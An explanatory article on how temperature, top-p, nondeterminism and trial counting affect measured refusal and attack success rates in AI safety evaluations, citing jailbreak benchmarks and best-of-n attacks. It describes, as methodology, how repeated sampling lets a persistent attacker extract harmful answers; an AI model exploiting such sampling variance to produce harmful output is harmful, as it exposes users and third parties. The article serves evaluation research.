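# Temperature, decoding settings and the counting of trials in AI safety experiments

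## How a model's response is sampled, cut off and counted

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text one piece at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce two different answers. Often they differ only in wording, but sometimes one is a refusal and the other is not.

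Researchers in AI safety measure how often models refuse dangerous requests, deceive their users or misbehave in some other way. To report a rate, they have to decide how to sample responses, how many to sample, when to cut a response off, and how to combine the responses into one number. Two careful teams can make different choices and publish different rates for the same model.

### From scores to text

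Models read and write in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature. The software draws one token and adds it to the text, and then the model scores the whole vocabulary again. A response of 300 tokens takes 300 draws, and the early draws affect the response most because all later ones depend on them. For example, a refusal usually follows when a response opens with an apology.

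Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. Temperature alone would change their chances like this (rounding takes two of the rows slightly over 100%):

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. If the lowest-scoring token opens a harmful answer, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes that opening nearly twelve times as likely. The effect depends only on the scores, so if the harmful opening has the highest score, the same change makes it less likely.

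At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software simply picks the highest-scoring token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and in the example it always picks the first token. Even at temperature zero, real systems may not produce the same text when given the same prompt twice.

### The other settings, and what happens when nobody sets them

Temperature is one of several decoding settings, which control how software samples text from a model. Two others, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

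Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p after finding that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, repeated the same phrase when they searched for the most probable text and drifted into nonsense when they sampled from the full distribution. They attributed the nonsense to the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of tokens are each very unlikely but together are sampled too often. A fixed k works badly because sometimes hundreds of next words are reasonable and sometimes only one or two are. Top-p keeps more tokens when the probability is spread across many of them and fewer when it is concentrated on a few.

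Temperature and top-p interact. If top-p is 0.9 and the software applies temperature first, then at temperature 1 the first two tokens in the example hold 91% of the probability, so the third drops out and its chance falls from 9% to zero. At temperature 2 the first two hold less than 90%, so the third stays in. A temperature reported without its top-p is therefore an incomplete description of the sampling. In safety work, top-p can be the more important of the two, because a behaviour that starts with an unlikely token may never appear in the measurements.

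The remaining settings need less explanation:

- The repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have appeared recently. A value of 1.0 switches it off.
- The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. With the same seed, prompt and settings, the software is meant to draw the same text again.
- The token limit is the greatest number of tokens a response may have. When a response reaches it before the model has finished, the result is truncation.
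- A stop condition is anything that ends a response: the model produces its end marker, the text matches a string that the experimenter listed in advance, or the response reaches the token limit.

When a user leaves a setting unspecified, the provider or the software supplies a default. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference*, the manual for a program that runs open models on the user's own machine, lists defaults of temperature 0.8, top-k of 40, top-p of 0.9, no repetition penalty and no token limit. Hugging Face's *Generation* gives greedy decoding as the default in version 4 of Transformers, a software library for running models. If the user turns sampling on, the defaults are temperature 1.0, top-k of 50 and no top-p cut. The default maximum length is 20 tokens including the prompt, which is too short for almost any answer.

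Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for programmers who call Claude, gives a default temperature of 1.0 (newer Claude models accept no other value). OpenAI's *Create a model response* allows temperatures from 0 to 2 and has no field for top-k or a seed.

Model makers add another layer. Many open models ship with a configuration file that overrides the library's values. For Llama 3.3 70B Instruct the file sets temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, according to Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?*

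Default settings also change over time. In April 2025, the *LLM Sampling Parameters Guide* (2025) listed Ollama's default repetition penalty as 1.1, but the manual now lists 1.0. An older copy of the manual on GitHub lists a default limit of 128 tokens, enough for perhaps a hundred words, while the current one lists no limit. So readers can tell which settings "we used default settings" refers to only if they know the program and its version.

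### One experiment, from prompt to headline

A team that wants to know how often a model complies with harmful requests might start with a list of prompts and access to the model, and expect to publish one percentage.

A team first chooses its decoding settings. It might keep the defaults, fix the temperature at zero, or copy an earlier paper. For two of its three models, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports temperature 0.8, top-k 40, top-p 0.9, repetition penalty 1.1 over the last 64 tokens, a context of 2,048 tokens and seed 0. The third model ran at temperature 0.6 and top-k 20, so any comparison between it and the others is partly a comparison of settings. The role of the seed is unclear, because the researchers drew 100 responses per request and got varied answers. Either the zero did not work as a fixed seed or the seed changed between calls.

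A trial is one response to one prompt under one set of settings, or one complete run if the model works as an agent through many steps. Running one trial per prompt takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether each verdict would change if the trial were repeated.

Some responses come back blank, stop mid-sentence or never arrive, and the team has to count each one as a refusal, drop it or try again. Providers do flag the cause. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* distinguishes a natural ending from a response that hit the token limit, one that filled the model's context window, and one that Claude declined to give. Anthropic recommends retrying declined requests on a different model. This is sensible in a product, but a refusal experiment that used the same code would replace the refusals it was meant to count with another model's responses.

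Truncation is harder to spot in models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *Create a Message* and OpenAI both count reasoning tokens towards the limit, so a model can reach it before writing any of its answer.

A judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model, then decides whether each response complied. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, in plain wording, and counted a request as answered if any of the 100 responses was judged to comply. The share of requests counted as answered was 100% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. One author's informal reading put it at about 42%. Some of the gap comes from gibberish, which the phrase list counts as compliance because it contains no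 refusal phrase. The 42% is not definitive because it rests on one person's judgement, but it suggests that the phrase list was the least accurate judge.

The last choice is how to add up. Say the team has five prompts and runs four trials on each, with these results:

| Prompt | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Share complied | Complied at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refused | refused | refused | refused | 0/4 | no |
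| B | refused | refused | complied | refused | 1/4 | yes |
| C | refused | refused | refused | complied | 1/4 | yes |
| D | complied | complied | refused | complied | 3/4 | yes |
| E | complied | complied | complied | complied | 4/4 | yes |

Each prompt in the table has a per-prompt probability, the chance that a single trial on that prompt shows the behaviour. The team sees only the share in the sixth column, which is a rough estimate of that probability when there are four trials. A prompt with a true 5% chance of compliance would still produce four refusals in a row about four times out of five, so prompt A may be less safe than it looks.

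The mean rate is the average of the per-prompt probabilities. Here the estimate is 9 compliant trials out of 20, or 45%. The best-of-n rate is the share of prompts with at least one compliant trial among n, which is 4 prompts out of 5, or 80%. This rate cannot fall as n grows. "Best" here means best for the attacker. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose verdict changes between trials or settings. Prompts B, C and D flip, so the rate is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

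A team that had run only the first trial or only the third would have reported 40% in either case, but the failures in the third trial included prompt B instead of D.

Papers on attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that count as answered. They compute it sometimes as a mean rate and sometimes as a best-of-n rate, so readers often can't tell from the label which rule was used. Nguyen and colleagues define it as a best-of-n rate and let the experimenter stop at the first success. Stopping early saves money and doesn't change the best-of-n rate, but it distorts the mean. In the table, it would leave 13 trials with 4 successes, and dividing successes by trials would give 31% instead of the 45% from the full set.

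Failed trials distort the rate in a similar way, but by less. Suppose the refusal of prompt D in trial 3 was really a blank response. If the team counts it as a refusal, the mean stays at 45%. If the team drops it and pools the remaining trials, the rate is 9 out of 19, or 47%. If the team drops it and averages the rates for each prompt, D becomes three out of three and the overall rate is 50%.

### Why these choices are called researcher degrees of freedom

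The same twenty responses have now given 40%, 45%, 47%, 50% and 80%, with the temperature and judge unchanged. Each figure is a valid result that a team could defend to a reviewer.

Psychologists call open choices like these researcher degrees of freedom, and in 2011 Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn used the idea to explain how honest researchers could produce false findings at a high rate. Researchers who can choose among many reasonable analyses after seeing the data tend to settle on one that gives an answer they like. The statisticians Gelman and Loken describe a garden of forking paths, in which the researcher follows and reports one path and readers never learn how many others were open.

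Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, carries the idea over to experiments on language models and sorts about thirty such choices into seven groups:

| Group | Some of the choices in it |
|---|---|
| Selecting the model | model family and version; temperature, top-p, top-k and seed; token and time limits |
| The model's surroundings | memory, tools, system messages, number of agents |
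| The prompt | wording, examples, length, order of instructions |
| Experimental design | tasks, test items, number of samples per condition |
| Processing responses | parsing rules, handling of refusals and blanks, retries |
| Analysis | what counts as the outcome, how to aggregate, which runs to exclude |
| Reporting | which models and conditions to show, whether to mention pilot studies |

The imaginary team's five decisions fall into four of these groups, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Three temperatures, two trial counts, three ways of handling blanks, three judges and two ways of adding up already make 108 versions of one study. Vaccaro argues that low cost makes the problem worse here than in psychology. Each new version of a study on people requires recruiting and paying more participants, while another version of a model experiment takes seconds and costs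 pennies. Readers of the paper also can't tell that a discarded version was ever run.

Vaccaro tested whether models share the human habit of anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, to show how widely results can vary. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed stronger anchoring than people do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. This is good evidence that selective reporting could support almost any conclusion about anchoring. However, Vaccaro did not vary temperature, so the results are not evidence about decoding settings, and much of the spread may reflect real differences between models and questions.

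Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, comes closer. Cummins used models to imitate survey respondents and crossed nine models with temperatures from 0 to 1.5 (or levels of reasoning effort, for models that use those instead), three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions. The 252 versions differed widely in how well they matched real people, and a version that did well on one criterion often did badly on another. When Cummins reran part of a published study in 66 alternative ways, the correlation with human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Here too, temperature varied along with other factors, so we can't tell from the range how much of the spread temperature caused. Neither study measures refusal or deception.

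### Three views of good practice

Researchers still disagree about how to sample responses and report the results. Some set the temperature to zero to reduce chance as far as possible and let others repeat the experiment. Others sample several responses per prompt at the settings that users actually get, and report the mean rate. Still others make many attempts on every prompt and report the best-of-n rate, reasoning that an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

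The disagreement is partly about technique, but much of it is about the estimand, the real-world quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. Greedy decoding tests only the response produced by choosing the top-scoring token at each step. The mean rate estimates what happens across ordinary use, provided the prompts resemble it, and the best-of-n rate estimates what a persistent person can extract in n tries. A model can look safe under greedy decoding and unsafe on the best-of-n rate, and both measurements can be correct.

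## Fixing temperature at zero, and how repeatable the results are

Safety benchmarks adopted greedy decoding because researchers wanted results they could compare. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, with so little overlap that nobody could tell which attack worked best. They replaced these with a single test of 510 harmful behaviours and used it to compare 18 attack methods across 33 models and defences. They also assumed that every model decodes greedily, citing efficiency as the reason and pointing to three papers from 2023 that had made the same assumption.

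Their definition of attack success rate depends on it:

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(x_i), y)

Here x_1 to x_N are prompts written to elicit a behaviour y, f(x_i) is the model's response to x_i, and the judge c returns 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if not. Writing the response as f(x_i) implies that each prompt has exactly one possible response. If that were true, every per-prompt probability would be 0 or 1, and the mean rate would equal the best-of-n rate for any n, so it would not matter which of the two a paper reported.

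*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) sets the temperature to zero for all models so that others can reproduce the results. It has 100 harmful behaviours and a public leaderboard for attacks and defences. JailbreakBench and HarmBench still use different token limits, 150 and 512 respectively, so greedy decoding alone did not give the field one standard.

Researchers still fix temperature at zero, especially for judges. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) sets its judges to temperature zero in every test but one, to make their verdicts as repeatable as possible. But *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists "greedy decoding only" among the faults of current practice.

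### The case for one common rule

The plainest argument for fixing temperature at zero and running each prompt once is that there are fewer responses to generate and judge. The main comparison in JailbreakBench tests four attacks on four models with 100 behaviours, which makes 1,600 responses. Ten trials per prompt would make it 16,000, not counting any tests of defences.

Greedy decoding should also remove sampling noise. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse or comply on 20 of 100 prompts, and always behaves the same way on each of the other 80. With one sampled response per prompt, its compliance rate would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The difference between two identical models' rates would have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a team could easily mistake noise for an improvement. If decoding were deterministic, identical models would get identical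 scores.

Repeatability matters most when a team tests a defence by running the same prompts with and without it and comparing the verdicts one by one. With greedy decoding, the team can attribute every changed verdict to the defence. If it instead samples one response per prompt, some verdicts would change even without the defence.

Temperature zero also makes top-k, top-p and the seed irrelevant, so differences in their defaults don't matter. Top-k and top-p never remove the highest-scoring token, and the seed has no effect because nothing is drawn at random. Only the repetition penalty and the token limit can still change the text, so "temperature zero" describes the sampling almost completely.

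There is some evidence that one response per prompt is enough when decoding is greedy. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that a single greedy response from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a single response at temperature 1. Larsen generally argues against relying on single responses, but recommends one per prompt for greedy decoding.

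### Why the same request can produce different text

These arguments assume that a model at temperature zero always gives the same output for the same prompt, but researchers have known for years that it may not. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT could write different programs for the same task at temperature zero, and called the cause "still controversial". Possible causes included rounding, unreliable calculations on GPUs (the chips that run most models), and designs that send each token through only part of the network.

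*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab blog post by Horace He, gave a fuller explanation in three steps.

The first reason results can vary at temperature zero is rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits and a scale, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it stores as 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which it stores as 1,010. Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

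Language models are especially prone to this because they usually run in 16-bit formats, which save memory by storing few digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that BF16, a common format, rounds 1.00012 to exactly 1.

Many engineers, as well as Yuan and colleagues, attributed changes in the order of addition to the GPU, which runs thousands of calculations in parallel. If it added the results as they came in, the order would vary from run to run. Horace He objects that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives the same result to the last bit. The calculations that produce a response rarely add numbers in the order they arrive.

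The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. A server groups requests into batches because a GPU is more efficient when it works on many at once. Each token score comes from long sums. When the batch is large, each GPU core can add up one sum from start to finish. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, spreads them over the cores and adds the subtotals at the end. The same numbers are therefore added in a different order.

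Users of a hosted model cannot see the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but to any one user the answers look random.

Finally, the small difference has to change which token is picked, and usually it does not, because the top token is well ahead. Yuan and colleagues show a case where it did. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding picked "know". In another run of the same prompt, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it picked "have". The rest of the two responses could then differ as well.

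He measured the effect by sending Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Token changes are not rare. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites measurements on five models and three benchmarks in which batching changed the chosen token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. The replacement was almost always among the model's top few candidates. If the changes were spread evenly, even the lower rate would put at least one into more than half of all 300-token responses. However, a change requires a near-tie between candidates, so the changes are spread unevenly, as the Feynman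 responses show.

### Making the results repeatable

The remedy is to write the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. When He switched to batch-invariant code, all 1,000 Feynman responses were identical. This is strong evidence for his explanation, because the model, prompt and temperature had not changed.

The new code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. The improved version is fast enough for a safety benchmark, since a second trial on every prompt would add more time. The makers of SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the method within two weeks, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. vLLM,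 a similar program, now has an option to turn it on.

Batch invariance does not guarantee the same text on different equipment, because another type of GPU or version of the software may add numbers in a different order. To measure how much this can matter, Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations. For the two models that answer without long reasoning, it was about 2 points.

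Reasoning models write far more before they answer, so they have more chances to reach a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues found that their near-ties are also often very close. The problem set was small too, so a few changed answers could change the score a lot. On a larger set of 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's score was only about 1 point.

Using 32-bit numbers nearly removed the variation, because with more digits the order of addition matters much less. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend 32-bit calculation to anyone who reports a single greedy run. When there is enough computing power, they prefer sampling several times at a higher temperature and reporting the average with error bars. To reduce the memory that 32-bit numbers require, they built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

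Other methods keep the fast calculation and check its output. LLM-42 checks every token against a slower, deterministic calculation. MarginGate does this only when the top two tokens have close scores, which happened in about 19% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B.

All these methods require control over the software that runs the model. Researchers who test a commercial model through its provider's servers lack that control and can't tell which batch sizes or GPUs produced their data. Papers still tend to treat temperature zero as deterministic. *The Great Pretender* (2026) states in its main text that a model at temperature zero always gives the same response, but notes in a footnote that responses from some of the models it tested varied.

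### How often a safety verdict changes

Most changes in wording don't affect the results of a safety experiment. A refusal that begins "I can't help with that" counts the same as one that begins "I'm not able to help". The important measure is how often the verdict changes, and published figures range from a fraction of a percent to 40%.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested the judge in aisev, an open-source set of safety tests from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code called the judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the pass or fail verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time. A single run would not have revealed this disagreement.

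Setting the temperature to zero made verdicts more repeatable, but not completely so. Even when Tamba also set top-k to 1, which leaves only the highest-scoring token to choose from, the verdicts on one or two of the seven items still changed between runs. The study made 690 calls to models from two providers, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to one company. But seven items is a very small sample, and all of them were borderline.

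*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some judges, asked to choose the safer of two responses, changed their votes between runs at temperature zero. Rounding can reverse a vote only when the judge scores the two options almost equally, so a reversal may mean that the responses are about equally safe. The paper recommends repeating such judgements and averaging them, which is sensible but means that a single run at temperature zero is not always enough.

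Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, studied the models being tested rather than their judges. The paper, accepted for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares responses to the same prompts at different batch sizes, always with greedy decoding. The first experiment used three small models and 31,410 scored responses. Under automatic scoring, 0.51% of safety verdicts changed with the batch, compared with 0.14% of results on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions.

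Those figures were too high. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Many of the rest were reworded refusals that the scoring software had misread. The corrected rate for the full set was about 0.16%, or one change in roughly 600 comparisons. That rate depends on one person's reading, but the correction shows that inaccurate scoring can make a model look less stable than it is.

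The share of safety verdicts that changed ranged from zero to 2.39% across 15 models. Nobody checked these changes by hand, so some may also be scoring errors. Safety verdicts were no more likely to change than other results, which suggests that the gap in the first experiment does not hold generally. The models whose wording changed most often also had the most changed verdicts.

Kadadekar then reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed in the first experiment. The verdict changed for 22 of them with standard software but for none with batch-invariant code, which also left every response word for word the same. This is good evidence that batching caused the changes on that equipment, though it covers only three small models and one serving program.

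The results look less contradictory when set beside the way each group of items was chosen:

| Study | What was tested | Choice of items | Verdicts that changed under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamba | judges | 7 borderline items | 1 or 2 of 7 (14% to 29%) |
| Kadadekar | 3 small models | full set | about 0.16%, after checking by hand |
| Kadadekar | 15 models | full set | 0% to 2.39%, unchecked |
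| Kadadekar | 3 small models | 55 prompts whose scores had changed before | 22 of 55 (40%) |

The same three models have rates of 0.16% and 40%, and most of the difference comes from the choice of prompts. Rounding can change a verdict only where refusal and compliance are nearly tied, which is true of few prompts. If one prompt in 200 were borderline and 30% of those changed, the rate for the full set would be 0.15%. Tamba's result and Kadadekar's are therefore compatible, even though one concerns judges and the other refusals.

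The number of runs also matters, because a verdict has more chances to change across twenty runs than across two. Larsen's figure of 5% to 12% of prompts changing at temperature zero is based on five runs per prompt and three possible labels instead of two, and it includes some inconsistency in the judge.

The effect on a headline rate is therefore usually small. At a rate of 0.16%, about one verdict would change in every six reruns of a 100-prompt benchmark. Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel out. In Kadadekar's 15-model comparison, 159 verdicts changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. The usual direction is unclear, though, because in a smaller experiment that varied the other requests in the batch, the change was towards compliance in 28 of 31 cases. Chao and colleagues had already described the randomness of GPU calculations as "usually negligible".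 They found that running a model on a hosting company's servers instead of their own changed the attack success rate by 1 to 3 percentage points at most.

The effect is much larger when a decision depends on a few items. If a model must pass each of ten tests before a company can release it, chance variation on one borderline test could decide the outcome. The effect may also be larger for the models that matter most today. Kadadekar's results don't cover very large models, and the mathematics results suggest that long reasoning makes greedy decoding less repeatable. How far this applies to refusal or deception is an open question.

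### Can one response per prompt rank models?

Even if greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, it would test only one response per prompt. That response is not necessarily the most likely one, because choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely text overall. If a model has a 40% chance of complying with a request when its responses are sampled, but the top-scoring first token begins a refusal, greedy decoding produces a refusal every time.

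Defenders of greedy decoding can reply that a benchmark only has to rank models, attacks and defences, not predict what users see. A ruler that is slightly too short still shows which of two people is taller, as long as you measure both with it.

The reply is convincing for large gaps. In JailbreakBench, the attack called Prompt with RS succeeded on 90% of behaviours against Llama 2, and none of the other three attacks exceeded 3%. No plausible amount of rounding would change that order. Against Vicuna, another open model, Prompt with RS scored 89% and JB-Chat scored 90%. This difference of one behaviour in 100 is very weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

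*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) offers some support from a test in which a judge scored 30 responses for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), five times each at three temperatures. The average spread between repeated scores rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between the judge's ranking and the intended one stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures. The responses were easy to put in order because they came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy. If the ranking is just as good at temperature 1, that is a reason to trust rankings in general, not to prefer temperature zero.

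Close rankings are also fragile because they depend on which prompts happen to be in the test. Greedy decoding cannot fix this, even if it makes every response perfectly repeatable. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, then recalculated the ranking thousands of times with prompts redrawn at random from the original set. The model in last place stayed there 99% of the time, but the top two kept their places only 68% of the time, and the middle four between 27% and 48%. The test did not concern safety, and it had at most about 20 prompts per model, so rankings from larger benchmarks should be more stable.

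The ruler comparison also assumes that greedy decoding distorts every model in the same way, and it may not. Take two imaginary models and 100 harmful prompts, and suppose that the first token settles whether the model complies:

| | Chance of complying | Rate under greedy decoding | Mean rate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 45% on all 100 prompts | 0% | 45% |
| Model Y | 60% on 10 prompts, 0% on the other 90 | 10% | 6% |

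Greedy decoding ranks Model X as the safer of the two, although its users would see harmful answers more than seven times as often. These numbers are deliberately extreme, and greedy decoding might well rank real models in the same order as sampling would, but the only way to find out is to sample their answers.

Repeatable results can still be wrong. Sarkar found that one model gave more consistent but less accurate answers than another. Fixing the temperature also does not help if the model is no longer available. Within ten weeks of Sarkar's measurements, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models, so nobody could repeat the full study.

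Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer let users set the temperature to zero. A benchmark that includes these models therefore can't use temperature zero for every model, and comparing their sampled responses with greedy responses from other models would mix two measurements.

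## Sampling as users do and reporting the average

Researchers who hold the second view want to know how often users would see a harmful answer. They sample several responses to each prompt at the settings users get, judge each response separately, and report the average rate of harmful answers with a margin of error.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* makes this argument for safety research and rejects greedy decoding as "unrealistic". Greedy decoding makes some models look safer than they are. It can also make an attack look more reliable than it is, because a prompt that works under greedy decoding may work only some of the time under sampling.

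Without greedy decoding, reruns are no longer identical, but Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, argue that identical output is the wrong test of a replication. They treat any single run as "one draw" from a distribution, and count a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results. By that standard, a second team can use different GPUs and batch sizes as long as its average agrees with the first team's within the margins of error, so those margins have to be accurate.

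### How precise the average is

The safety researchers rely on statistics from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool that the team could have used. Suppose there are N prompts with K trials on each, and p_i is the per-prompt probability for prompt i. Chance then affects the mean rate through both which prompts are drawn and how the trials on each prompt turn out.

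One is the choice of prompts. Some sets happen to contain more prompts that the model complies with, and the variance of the per-prompt probabilities, Var(p_i), measures how much this matters. The other is the sampling of responses. A single trial on prompt i is like tossing a biased coin, which has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and averaging K independent trials divides that by K. Averaging over N prompts divides everything by N:

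Var(mean rate) = [Var(p_i) + E(p_i(1 − p_i)) / K] / N

E stands for the average over prompts. The square root of the result is the standard error, and with enough prompts the estimate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time.

Take a model with a mean rate of 20% and Var(p_i) = 0.04, so that per-prompt probabilities typically lie about 20 points from the mean. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is the mean, minus its square, minus the variance, or 0.2 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.12. The formula then gives these standard errors:

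| Prompts | Trials per prompt | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | no limit | no limit | 2.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

The first ten trials per prompt greatly reduce the error, but all later trials combined can remove only another 0.3 points. With 100 prompts, the error cannot fall below 2.0 points, because extra trials don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompts. Running 400 prompts once each is as precise as running 100 prompts an unlimited number of times.

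Miller advises raising K only until the sampling term is small compared with Var(p_i). In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second trial removes a third of the variance, six trials remove five ninths, and no number of trials can remove more than two thirds.

Precision also levels off in safety tests. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran about 90 safety prompts on four models, with up to 100 responses per prompt, and found that going beyond 20 to 50 responses added little precision.

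The "two standard errors" rule is unreliable when there are few prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The rule fails completely when the measured rate is 0% or 100%. If a model refuses all 100 prompts in one trial each, the usual formula gives a compliance rate of 0% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 0% to 3.7%. Refusal rates near 100% are common in safety work, so this problem matters more there than in most fields.

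### Counting prompts, not responses

If a team runs ten trials on each of 100 prompts, the 1,000 verdicts are not 1,000 independent observations. Treating them as independent in the example above would give a standard error of 1.3 points instead of the correct 2.3, and the team's "95%" interval would contain the true rate only about 72% of the time.

It is a mistake to count repeated trials on one prompt as independent, because their results tend to be similar. A model that complied with a request once is more likely than average to comply with it again. If the model always does the same thing on a given prompt, trials after the first add no information.

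The simplest fix is to calculate the share of compliant trials for each prompt, then calculate the standard error from those shares. For the five prompts in the first section's table, this gives a standard error of 18 points, compared with 11 points when the 20 responses are pooled. The larger error fairly reflects how little can be learned from five prompts.

Statisticians call such groups clusters, and a clustered standard error allows for the resemblance within them. Miller gives the general formula, in which n is the total number of scores, s_i is one score and s̄ is the mean:

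SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different scores in the same cluster. If the scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the naive figure remains about right.

Prompts can form clusters too. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on mathematics problems written from templates. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the right score about half the time. Resampling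 whole templates, a standard correction, raised this coverage to only 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ.

Harmful requests probably vary more than maths problems that differ only in their details, and Qiu found a much weaker effect among coding tasks from the same software project. But *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* describes AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, as highly repetitive in structure, so it probably provides less information than 520 independent requests would.

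Published reports sometimes omit the information readers need to correct for any of this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines the model card for Claude 2, which lists four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt at temperature 1, or 1,640 in total, but the card counts only prompts. If a prompt counted as harmful when any of its five responses was, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a mean rate of 0.2% to 1.2%. Kaur asks evaluators to publish the number of responses per prompt, the exact count of failures in the same unit, and the correlation within clusters.

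### Leaving the temperature alone

Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make responses vary less and so shrink the error bars.

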